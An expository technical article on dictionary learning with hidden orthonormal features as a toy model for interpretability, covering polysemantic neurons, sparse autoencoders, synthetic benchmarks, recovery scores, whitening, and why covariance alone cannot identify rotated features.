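# Recovering hidden orthonormal features from inputs that mix them: dictionary learning as a toy model of superposition

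## Features, neurons and the search for a basis

Dictionary learning is the task of inferring, from a collection of vectors alone, the building blocks that make them up and the amount of each block in every vector. It has a long history in signal processing and neuroscience, and in the 2020s it also became a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what trained neural networks compute by examining their internal parts. In one of its simplest versions, the blocks all have the same length and are at right angles to one another. This toy model is simple enough for exact proofs and close enough to the real problem that failure on it is a reason to doubt a method.

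### Activation vectors and neurons

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer outputs a list of d numbers, the input's activation vector at that layer, which we can picture as an arrow in d-dimensional space. A neuron is one position in that list, and the neuron basis is the set of coordinate axes, one per neuron.

These axes matter more in some parts of a network than in others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors into which a language model first converts words. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and the weights applied to the embeddings by M⁻¹, leaves the model's outputs unchanged but changes what every coordinate means. The individual axes of the embedding space are therefore arbitrary. In a network's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, a non-linear function acts on each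 hidden unit separately, which gives the axes a special role, but meaningful directions still need not line up with them.

Interpretability would be much easier if every neuron responded to one recognisable thing. Some do, but others respond to several, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. One neuron, in the image model Inception v1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The other, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

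Researchers have recently disagreed about how common polysemantic neurons are in current models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise found that most neurons in a related model have a single dominant role, though some are polysemantic. Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a neuron by the inputs that activate it or by its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that fires both on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but in both cases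 the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". These findings do not address the mathematical question of whether an observer could find features that do not line up with neurons.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual alternative to the single neuron is the direction. A feature is a unit vector in activation space that stands for one property of the input, such as "this text is in French", and it may point along a neuron's axis or anywhere else. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode properties as directions of this kind, and the contributions of the directions add:

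x ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

Here x is the activation vector, f₁ to fₙ are the features, and the coefficient sᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present in the input. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) distinguishes two properties of this formula. The first is that features compose by addition, so two features present together produce the sum of their vectors. The second is that intensity corresponds to scaling, so a stronger presence lengthens a feature's vector without changing its direction. Only the step from coefficients to activations has to be linear. The network may use any amount of non-linear computation to find the coefficients, for example to work out whether a text is in French, which is a complicated function of its letters.

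The standard illustration is arithmetic on word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on such analogies in one test but less than 30% in a larger one.

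Lee and colleagues also question whether the hypothesis, as commonly stated, is testable. The strong form covers every feature a network uses, and it has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form covers only some features, so hardly any experiment could refute it. Whether the hypothesis seems to hold also depends on what one counts as a feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear read-outs told black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but told "my disc" from "your disc" with 99% accuracy. The toy model avoids these difficulties by assuming that the formula holds exactly and for a fixed list of features.

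### Dictionaries, sparsity and rotations

Write the n features as the columns of a matrix F and the coefficients as a list s, and the formula shrinks to

x = Fs.

The matrix F is the dictionary. Dictionary learning is the problem of recovering F, and the s behind each observation, from many samples of x alone.

The usual extra assumption is sparsity, which means that most coefficients are zero for any one input. An English text about cricket has no use for a feature that stands for French, or for tax law, or for most other subjects. In symbols,

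P(sᵢ ≠ 0) = θ,

with θ well below 1, so that an average input contains nθ features.

A dictionary is orthonormal when its features have unit length and are mutually perpendicular:

FᵀF = I,

where I is the identity matrix. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d such directions. In return, reading the coefficients becomes trivial for anyone who has the dictionary. Since Fᵀx = FᵀFs = s, the inner product of x with a feature gives that feature's coefficient, with nothing added by the others. This is more than linear representation alone provides. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats as two distinct claims that a network represents features linearly and that a linear map can read them back; for orthonormal features the second follows from the first.

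A rotation is a change of coordinates that preserves lengths and angles. Its matrix R satisfies

RᵀR = I,

a condition that also admits reflections, though the difference is unimportant here. Rotations are the source of the difficulty in the orthonormal problem. For any n × n rotation R,

x = Fs = (FR)(Rᵀs),

so FR is another orthonormal dictionary that reproduces every observation perfectly. What the rival dictionary generally lacks is sparse coefficients, because Rᵀ spreads a list with one non-zero entry over several entries. Any method that looks only at how well a dictionary reproduces the data will therefore be unable to choose between F and FR.

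### Mixing and superposition

A neuron can respond to several features because the features are rotated relative to the neuron axes, or because there are too many features for all of them to be perpendicular. Inspecting the neuron alone does not show which explanation is correct.

Suppose a layer of two neurons represents two perpendicular features, each at 45° to the axes: f₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and f₂ = (−1, 1)/√2. If the features have coefficients s₁ and s₂, the first neuron's activation is (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and the second's is (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, so anyone who studied them one at a time would report two polysemantic neurons. The layer has lost no information, because rotating the axes by 45° gives coordinates that each carry one feature. This arrangement is called mixing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same example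 to argue that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system. Rotation does not change the angles between features, so those angles are independent of the choice of axes.

Three features in the same plane cannot all be perpendicular, whatever axes are chosen. If they are spread evenly, they are 120° apart and each pair has an inner product of −1/2. When only the second feature is present, with coefficient 1, the inner product of x with the first feature is therefore −1/2, but the correct reading is 0. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and the false reading is called interference. A non-linear read-out can partly suppress interference when the coefficients are sparse.

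Some definitions of superposition require more features than dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, instead require that the features overlap and that some decoder can recover their coefficients to a stated accuracy. Even a set of fewer than d features can meet this definition. Orthonormal features are not in superposition under either definition, since they neither outnumber the dimensions nor overlap.

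The orthonormal model includes mixing but not superposition. This makes it a poor model of large language models if they do hold far more features than dimensions. But it also makes failures easier to diagnose, because when a method returns the wrong directions, the cause cannot be that there are more features than dimensions.

A neuron can also become polysemantic in ways other than mixing and superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a single neuron, either on or off, in a network that has to predict the next token from four equally common and mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D. The average cross-entropy (the usual training loss of language models) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8, if the neuron fires only for A, and ln 2, or about 0.7, if it fires for either A or B. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron, and no later analysis of its activations could separate A from B, because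 its activation is the same for both. This cannot happen when F is orthonormal, because x then determines every coefficient.

### Sparse autoencoders

In interpretability, the common tool for estimating a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that researchers train to reconstruct its input while few hidden units are active. It is a recent addition to an old family: Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to work on sparse coding from the 1990s onwards. In the form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

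z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder subtracts an offset b_dec from the activation vector, multiplies the result by a matrix W_enc and adds a second offset, b_enc. The function σ then sets weak values to zero. In the simplest case, σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of the output z is the activation of one hidden unit, or latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by its direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to form the reconstruction x̂. Apart from the offset, this is the formula x = Fs with z in place of s, so the columns of W_dec are the SAE's estimate of the features.

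Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss small. In the classic version the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents' activations. A larger λ buys sparser activations at the price of a worse reconstruction. Designers usually hold the columns of W_dec to unit length, since otherwise training could evade the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to match. Newer designs often drop the penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, while a BatchTopK SAE applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, so that the number can vary from one input to the next around an average of k. That average number of active latents is the L0 of the SAE. Many versions also add a small auxiliary term to the loss that keeps latents from falling permanently silent.

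Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer of 512 neurons. They had tried classic dictionary-learning algorithms but chose the simpler SAEs, partly because they can handle that much data. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot access. When features outnumber dimensions, the SAE's simple encoder is a limitation, because finding the sparsest coefficients exactly is computationally intractable in general. With an orthonormal dictionary, the ideal read-out is Fᵀx, a single matrix multiplication, which is also the encoder's first step.

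None of these losses contains a term for the true features. An SAE's loss is low when it reconstructs the data accurately from sparse activations, and showing that the true dictionary gives the lowest loss requires a separate argument.

### The case for synthetic data

Nobody can check the features an SAE finds in a real network, because nobody knows the true ones. If an SAE trained on a language model yields a latent that fires on legal text in German, the network may have a feature for exactly that, or two features that the SAE has merged, or a broader feature of which the SAE has found a fragment. Nobody can tell which, so nobody can count the SAE's errors. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of success, comparable to the test loss in ordinary machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory. Researchers rely instead on indirect measures, such as how well a written description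 of a latent predicts when it fires. Shi and colleagues caution that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting point have scored close to fully trained ones on several of these measures.

With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses F, draws the coefficients s at random, computes x = Fs and gives the method only x. The experimenter can then compare the learned directions with the true ones. A common way to score the match is to pair each column of W_dec with a different true feature, choosing the pairs to maximize total agreement, and average the absolute cosine similarity across pairs. A score of 1 means that the two directions in each pair lie along the same line. Synthetic data can also be used to test indirect measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs on synthetic activations and checks whether commonly used scores rise and fall with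 true quality.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their synthetic benchmark a lower-bound test. An SAE that fails when the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model, where the hypothesis may be false. Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence, because its creators generated the data to satisfy the assumptions.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on data built from 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active in each sample. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. Three designs, including BatchTopK, explained 67 to 73% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the true features. A plain TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two variants of the data. On a real network, where the true features are unknown, the three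 unsuccessful SAEs would have appeared to reconstruct the data moderately well, and their failure would have gone unnoticed. However, the data combined mixing with superposition, with 32 features per dimension, so the result does not show how the SAEs would perform with mixing alone.

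## The model of hidden orthonormal features

A test of mixing alone needs data whose features are perpendicular by construction. The experimenter fixes a dictionary F of n such features and draws a fresh list of coefficients s at random for every sample:

x = Fs, with FᵀF = I and n ≤ d.

The observer sees only x and collects p samples of it as the columns of a matrix X. Then X = FS, where both F and S are unknown. The basic version has no noise.

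Most theorems concern the case n = d, where the features form a full set of axes and F is a rotation. Mathematicians call such an F an orthogonal dictionary. If n is smaller than d, all the samples lie in an n-dimensional subspace. With enough samples to span that subspace, the observer can find it and choose n coordinates inside it, which reduces the problem to the case where the number of features equals the dimension.

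### Laws for the coefficients

The same F can produce very different data, depending on how the experimenter draws s. Four laws are common.

Under the on/off law, a feature is either present with coefficient 1 or absent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, use this law with two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, so every sample is one of four vectors: 0, f₁, f₂ or f₁ + f₂. In their basic setting, f₁ is present with probability 0.25 and f₂, independently, with probability 0.2, so 60% of the samples are the zero vector and only 5% contain both features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) applies the same law to 10 to 100 nearly perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each present with probability 0.2. The law also suits data in which each feature marks the presence of a pattern. In *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Shi, Wei and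 Liang (2022) give the example of images that contain lines and rectangles, with a list of zeros and ones recording which patterns are in each image. Shi, Wei and Liang subtract the mean from the data before training a network on it, because on/off coefficients have a positive average.

The {−1, 0, 1} law adds a sign, with −1 and 1 equally likely. Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, use this law with fewer orthonormal features than dimensions, and add dense noise. They make each coefficient non-zero with a probability slightly above 1/n. If the probability were exactly 1/n and n were large, about 37% of samples would contain no features.

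Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients are the standard choice in proofs. Each is the product of an on/off variable, which equals 1 with probability θ, and an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Bai, Jiang and Sun (2019) study this law in *Subgradient Descent Learns Orthogonal Dictionaries*, with a square F and with θ between 1/n and 1/2, so that samples contain at least one feature on average. Sun, Qu and Wright (2015) explain in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere* that the problem ranges from very easy to impossible depending on θ. When θ is tiny, most non-zero samples are scaled copies of a single feature. At θ = 1 no coefficient is zero, and other dictionaries fit the data equally well. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, use the name Bernoulli–Gaussian for a different model, in which the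 coefficients are on/off and the Gaussian part is noise added to x.

For SAEs, whose latents cannot go below zero, experimenters often prefer non-negative coefficients of varying strength. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, set

sᵢ = aᵢ · ReLU(μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ),

where aᵢ is an on/off variable, μᵢ is the typical strength of feature i, σᵢ is its spread and εᵢ is standard normal. With μᵢ = 1 and σᵢ = 0 this becomes the on/off law. With a large spread, the ReLU turns some of the draws into zeros, so the feature is present less often than aᵢ alone would suggest.

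| Law | Value when non-zero | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off | 1 | θ | θ(1 − θ) |
| {−1, 0, 1} | −1 or 1, equally likely | 0 | θ |
| Bernoulli–Gaussian | standard normal | 0 | θ |
| Non-negative, varying strength | positive | positive | depends on μ and σ |

These laws don't specify whether features occur independently of one another. Proofs usually assume that they do, but Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, use weaker conditions. They require that no pair of features occurs together much more or less often than chance would suggest, and that the non-zero values are pairwise independent. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the on/off variables a chosen correlation matrix to measure how correlation affects SAEs.

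### An example in two dimensions

Take two neurons and two features, f₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and f₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their inner product is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Written out neuron by neuron, x = Fs becomes

x₁ = 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂

x₂ = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂.

Here are three inputs, with the inner product of x and each feature in the last two columns.

| Coefficients s | Activations x | f₁ · x | f₂ · x |
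|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, −2) | (1.2, −1.6) | 0 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | (0.2, 1.4) | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons respond to both features, so their activations don't reliably show which features are present. When s = (1, 1), both features are present, but the first neuron's activation is only 0.2 because the contributions 0.8 and −0.6 nearly cancel. Its largest activation in the table, 1.2, comes from an input without f₁. The inner products in the last two columns, however, equal the coefficients. For the last input, f₁ · x = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 1.

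An observer who does not know F could reproduce all three inputs perfectly by using the neuron axes as the dictionary, but this would take six non-zero coefficients, while the true features need only four. With many samples, the difference becomes visible in a scatter plot. If the coefficients are Bernoulli–Gaussian with θ = 0.1, then 81% of the samples lie at the origin, 18% lie on one of two lines through it, and 1% lie elsewhere, so the plot shows a tilted cross whose arms point along the features.

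### Finding the coefficients and finding the features

The example shows how easy it is to find s when the dictionary F is known. Finding sparse coefficients with a known dictionary is called compressed sensing or sparse recovery, and Arora and colleagues point out that it is usually easier than finding the dictionary itself.

For any dictionary of unit vectors, the inner product of x with feature i is

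fᵢ · x = sᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ)sⱼ.

The sum on the right is the interference, which vanishes when F is orthonormal. The orthonormal read-out is also robust to noise. Because the features are perpendicular unit vectors, an error of a given length in x causes an error of at most that length in s. In Wen and Li's model, the noise vector is far longer than the signal, but it is spread over so many dimensions that little of it points along any one feature. We can therefore still tell from the inner products which features are present.

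A dictionary that is square and invertible but not orthonormal also has a linear read-out, s = F⁻¹x, though the inverse can magnify noise. When features outnumber dimensions, F has no inverse and infinitely many lists s fit the same x, so the observer has to search among them for a sparse one. Vafaii and colleagues prove a limit on what a one-layer encoder can do when features overlap. They assume on/off coefficients and Gaussian noise, and consider the probability that a given feature is present. If some other feature is neither perpendicular nor parallel to the given one, no formula that first reduces x to one weighted sum can give that probability exactly for every x. A single weighted sum is enough for a feature perpendicular to all the others.

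The features would be easy to find if the coefficients were known, since X = FS would then be an ordinary system of linear equations. The problem is difficult because both are unknown. It also requires a minimum amount of data, because a feature that never occurs in the samples has no effect on them. Sun and colleagues note that seeing every feature takes on the order of (1/θ) log n samples. For example, with 100 features and θ = 0.05, 90 samples will miss one feature on average, while the probability that 200 samples will miss any is less than half a per cent.

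An error in the estimate of F causes an error in the estimate of s. Suppose the estimate of f₁ is 10° off, tilted towards f₂. Its inner product with x is then 0.985s₁ + 0.174s₂, so the estimate of s₁ includes about a sixth of s₂. A better encoder cannot fix this if it keeps the wrong directions. Vafaii and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues in which replacing an SAE's encoder with a more powerful, iterative method, while keeping the learned dictionary, did not close the gap in feature recovery.

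### What counts as recovery

No method can be expected to return F itself. Swap f₁ and f₂ in the example, and swap the coefficients to match, and the observations are the same. Reverse the arrow f₁ and the sign of s₁, and again they are the same. In general,

x = Fs = (FP)(Pᵀs)

for every signed permutation P, a matrix with a single 1 or −1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Unlike most rotations, a signed permutation leaves the number of non-zero coefficients unchanged. If the coefficients are independent, follow one common law and are symmetric around zero, it also leaves their whole distribution unchanged, so that not even unlimited data could favour F over FP. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ4-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group*, therefore count a dictionary as recovered if a method finds any signed permutation of it. Restricting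 the coefficients to zero and above removes the freedom to flip signs.

There are 2ⁿn! signed permutations, with 8 for two features and about 3.7 billion for ten. They are harmless relabellings to the observer, but they complicate the search. Convex problems are the best-understood kind of optimization problem, and in them the average of two best solutions is also a best solution. Here F and −F are equally good, but their average is the zero matrix, which is not a solution. Sun and colleagues doubt that the problem has a useful convex version, partly because it has so many isolated solutions.

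If the dictionary's columns can have any length, there is a further ambiguity, because we can double a feature and halve its coefficient without changing the input. Requiring the columns to have unit length removes this ambiguity. *Math for AI safety* (2026) summarises the classical results on general dictionaries, which show that the data determine the dictionary up to relabelling and rescaling if the coefficients are exactly sparse and the sets of features that occur together are varied enough. It also states that network activations violate these conditions because their features co-occur.

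To score an estimate, an experimenter finds the largest absolute cosine similarity between each learned direction and any true feature, then averages these values. The absolute value and the free choice of partner make the score independent of sign and order. The score does not penalize duplicates. If an SAE in the two-dimensional example learned f₁ twice and missed f₂, both of its directions would match f₁ perfectly and it would score 1. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead matches each true feature to its nearest latent, which would give (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. One-to-one pairing also gives 0.5. However, the version of one-to-one pairing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use for *SynthSAEBench* averages over only as many pairs as there are latents or features, whichever is fewer, so an SAE with 10 latents can score 1 on data with 50 features by finding 10 of them.

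Scores also need a baseline. In the two-dimensional example, the neuron axes score 0.8 without any learning. In 100 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.1 with any given feature and roughly 0.27 with the nearest of 100 features, so a high score is better evidence of recovery there. A high score can still come with a noticeable error, though. The estimate that was 10° off had a cosine of 0.985, but it still picked up a sixth of another feature's coefficient.

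Theorems tend to use stricter criteria than experiments. Bai and colleagues require ‖f̂ᵢ − fᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every feature, after reordering and sign flips. For unit vectors the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos φ, where φ is the angle between them, so ε = 0.1 requires a cosine of at least 0.995. A method that completely misses a few features fails this criterion, even if its average error is low.

### Whitening

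The assumption that features are perpendicular is weaker than it looks. Let A be any square invertible dictionary, with columns at any angles, and let the coefficients be independent with mean zero and equal variance θ. The covariance of the data is then θAAᵀ. The observer can estimate this matrix from the samples and undo its effect with the following change of coordinates, which Zhai and colleagues take from the work of Sun, Qu and Wright:

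X ← ((1/(pθ)) XXᵀ)^(−1/2) X.

As p grows, the matrix in the outer brackets approaches AAᵀ, so the new data are (AAᵀ)^(−1/2)As. Call the new dictionary F = (AAᵀ)^(−1/2)A. It satisfies

FFᵀ = (AAᵀ)^(−1/2) AAᵀ (AAᵀ)^(−1/2) = I,

and a square matrix with FFᵀ = I also has FᵀF = I. The whitened data therefore come from an orthonormal dictionary with exactly the same coefficients. Once the observer has found F, reversing the change of coordinates gives A.

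For example, let A have the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart. Then AAᵀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse square root has rows (2, −1)/√5 and (−1, 3)/√5. Multiplying the columns of A by this matrix gives (2, −1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, which are perpendicular unit vectors.

With a finite number of samples, the result is only approximately orthonormal. Zhai and colleagues state the reduction for methods that optimize a smooth function. In the theorem of Sun and colleagues, the amount of data required depends on the condition number of A, which is large when some of its columns are nearly parallel. If the coefficients have a non-zero mean, as under the on/off law, the observer must first subtract the mean of the data. Unequal variances do little harm because whitening rescales the coefficients to a common variance.

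Correlated coefficients are a more serious problem, because whitening then makes the features no longer perpendicular. If two orthonormal features have coefficients of equal variance with correlation ρ, the cosine of the angle between them after whitening is −ρ. At ρ = 0.5, features that began 90° apart end up 120° apart. A method that then searches for perpendicular directions would always get at least one of them wrong.

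The reduction also fails when n is greater than d. Whitening still achieves FFᵀ = I, but FᵀF is an n × n matrix of rank d, so it cannot be the identity. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, 120° apart, independent coefficients of equal variance produce data that already have the same variance in every direction. Whitening can only scale the whole plane uniformly, which leaves the angles at 120°.

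### Origins in vision and sound

The model has two main ancestors, one in neuroscience and one in signal processing. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field wrote an image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions that did not have to be orthogonal. They looked for functions that reproduced the patches accurately while most weights stayed close to zero. They first tested the method on artificial images with known components: single pixels, gratings (regular stripes), and Gabor functions (small striped blobs), which overlap. Pixels are orthogonal to one another, and so are the gratings of a Fourier basis, so the first two tests were in effect early versions of the orthonormal model. The method recovered the components in all three tests. It then learned 192 localised, oriented functions from 16 × 16 pixel patches of natural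 scenes, and these functions resembled the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex.

Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, turned to the case of more functions than dimensions, and much later work followed them. Orthonormal dictionaries still attracted interest. Sun and colleagues note that most classic hand-designed dictionaries, such as the discrete cosine transform and wavelets, are orthogonal. They add that learned orthogonal dictionaries are competitive at tasks such as removing noise from images and permit faster algorithms.

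Blind source separation is an earlier form of this problem from signal processing. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 1999) introduces it with two people speaking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. The microphones correspond to neurons, the voices to coefficients, and each voice's set of weights across the microphones to a feature. Independent component analysis (ICA) solves the problem by assuming that the sources are statistically independent and not Gaussian. It does not require sparsity. Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients with θ below 1 satisfy the assumptions of both ICA and sparse dictionary learning, so methods from either field apply to them.

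Xie, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning*, place both traditions in a family that starts with factor analysis, a statistical method that can explain pupils' scores on many tests by a few hidden abilities. These models all write x as a matrix times a hidden vector, and differ mainly in what they assume about that vector. Factor analysis assumes that the vector is Gaussian, ICA that its entries are independent, sparse coding that most of them are zero, and non-negative matrix factorisation that none are negative. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) adds that a class of fast algorithms based on power iteration can learn several of these models.

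Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* brought the practice of testing on known components to SAEs. It aimed at superposition, and reported that a simple SAE could recover the features built into a toy dataset of neural activations. Chanin and colleagues later went back to perpendicular features and gave the SAE a single latent for two of them, f₁ and f₂. When the two features occurred independently, the latent matched f₁ exactly, but the decoder's offset pointed along f₂ with length 0.2, the probability that f₂ was present.

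## Why correlations between neurons are usually not enough

The covariance matrix of a set of activation vectors lists the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair. In the standard version of the orthonormal model, this matrix contains no information about the directions of the features, so finding them requires knowing something more about the coefficients. The usual assumption is that the coefficients are sparse, but it is enough for them to be independent and non-Gaussian.

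### What the covariance matrix contains

The covariance of x = Fs is

Cov(x) = F Cov(s) Fᵀ.

If the coefficients are uncorrelated and all have variance v, then Cov(s) = vI and

Cov(x) = vFFᵀ.

With as many features as dimensions, FFᵀ is the identity, so Cov(x) = vI. With fewer features, FFᵀ is the projection onto their span. The data then have variance v in every direction within the span and no variance perpendicular to it. The covariance matrix therefore reveals which subspace the features occupy, but not where they lie inside it. For any n × n rotation R,

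(FR)(FR)ᵀ = FRRᵀFᵀ = FFᵀ,

so F and FR fit the matrix equally well.

In the earlier example with f₁ = (0.8, 0.6), f₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients at θ = 0.1, both neurons respond to both features, and each has variance 0.1. The two features' contributions to the covariance cancel, giving 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0, so the neurons are uncorrelated. They are still not independent, because the second neuron's activation is 0.75 times the first's when only f₁ is present and −1.33 times the first's when only f₂ is present.

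Principal component analysis (PCA) uses only the covariance matrix. It finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to that one, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. When the variance is the same in every direction, PCA can return any orthonormal basis. In a finite sample, chance differences in variance determine which one it returns, so two samples from the same dictionary will generally give two unrelated bases.

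For the same reason, Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja describe whitening as "only half ICA" in their textbook. An arbitrary n × n dictionary has n² unknown entries. Whitening reduces the problem to finding a rotation, which has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters. For 100 features, that leaves 4,950 unknowns out of 10,000. If the dictionary is orthonormal and the feature variances are equal, whitening only rescales the data, and all 4,950 unknowns remain.

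The mean of the data sometimes helps. Under the on/off law with the same θ for every feature, the mean of x is θ(f₁ + … + fₙ), which gives the direction of the features' sum. This is enough to identify two features, because they must lie 45° to either side of their sum. With three or more, we can still rotate all the features about their sum without changing the mean or the covariance. If the coefficients are symmetric around zero, the mean of x is zero, so it doesn't help.

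### When the variances differ

The situation changes if the coefficients have different variances v₁, …, vₙ. The covariance matrix is then

Cov(x) = v₁f₁f₁ᵀ + … + vₙfₙfₙᵀ.

Multiplying this matrix by f₁ gives v₁f₁, because f₁ is perpendicular to all the other features. So each feature is an eigenvector, with its variance as the eigenvalue. If no two variances are equal, these eigenvectors are unique up to sign, and PCA recovers the features. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) includes this as the simplest case of a more general uniqueness theorem. Apart from distinct variances, recovery requires only that the coefficients be uncorrelated, so they can be dense, Gaussian, or dependent in ways that leave their correlations at zero. If several features share a variance, PCA recovers the others but determines the tied ones only up to a rotation among themselves.

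Toy data can easily meet this condition. In the two-feature experiment of Chanin and colleagues, the coefficients have variances 0.1875 and 0.16. With enough data, PCA would recover both. How much data it needs depends on the gap between the variances. For two independent coefficients and p samples, the typical error in the estimated directions is roughly

√(v₁v₂) / (|v₁ − v₂| √p)

radians. In this case that is about 11° with 1,000 samples and 3.6° with 10,000. PCA is thus a sensible baseline for any experiment on perpendicular features that differ in frequency or strength.

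The exception depends heavily on the features being perpendicular, because PCA always returns perpendicular directions. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, explains that this is because PCA can impose independence only up to the second order, that is, on variances and covariances. Suppose that two features are 80° apart and have uncorrelated coefficients with variances 2 and 1. The first principal component is then 9° from the first feature, and the second component is 19° from the second feature. More data would not reduce these errors. With variances of 1.1 and 1 and the same 80° angle, the errors grow to 32° and 42°.

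Perpendicularity matters so much because it reduces the number of unknowns. A covariance matrix in n dimensions has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries. An orthonormal dictionary has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters and the variances add n more, for a total of n(n + 1)/2, so there are just enough entries to determine both. A dictionary of unit vectors at arbitrary angles has n(n − 1) free parameters, twice as many as an orthonormal one, and the covariance matrix cannot determine all of them along with the variances.

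Other restrictions on the dictionary can replace perpendicularity. *Sparse Gaussian ICA* (Abrahamsen and Rigollet, 2018) assumes that the dictionary is a sparse random matrix, so each feature involves only some of the neurons. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that recovers the features from the covariance matrix alone, even if several coefficients are Gaussian. However, this assumption treats the neuron basis as special, whereas mixing can spread every feature over every neuron. An observer who doesn't know that the dictionary is sparse, and doubts that the features are perpendicular, will whiten the data, which again leaves an unknown rotation.

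### Why Gaussian coefficients hide the features

With equal variances, the observer has to look beyond the covariance matrix. If the coefficients are independent and Gaussian, this does not help either. Take n = d and let every coefficient have mean zero and variance v. The density of s is

p(s) = (2πv)^(−n/2) exp(−‖s‖²/2v),

which depends only on the length of s. To obtain the density of x, substitute s = Fᵀx. Because F is a rotation, it preserves volumes and lengths, so ‖Fᵀx‖ = ‖x‖ and

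p(x) = (2πv)^(−n/2) exp(−‖x‖²/2v).

The formula no longer contains F, and neither does the joint density of many independent samples, which is a product of such terms. Any statistic therefore has the same distribution for every orthonormal dictionary, so no method can do better than guessing, even with unlimited data and computing power. If there are fewer features than dimensions, the same argument applies within the features' span.

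Hyvärinen and Oja give this proof for two coefficients. In *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, Forré (2026) extends the conclusion to dictionaries that are not orthonormal. If the coefficients are independent standard Gaussians, then A and AR produce the same distribution of inputs for any matrix A and any rotation R.

Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients become Gaussian at θ = 1. In the two-dimensional example, raising θ fills the gaps between the arms of the tilted cross until, at θ = 1, the plot is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle.

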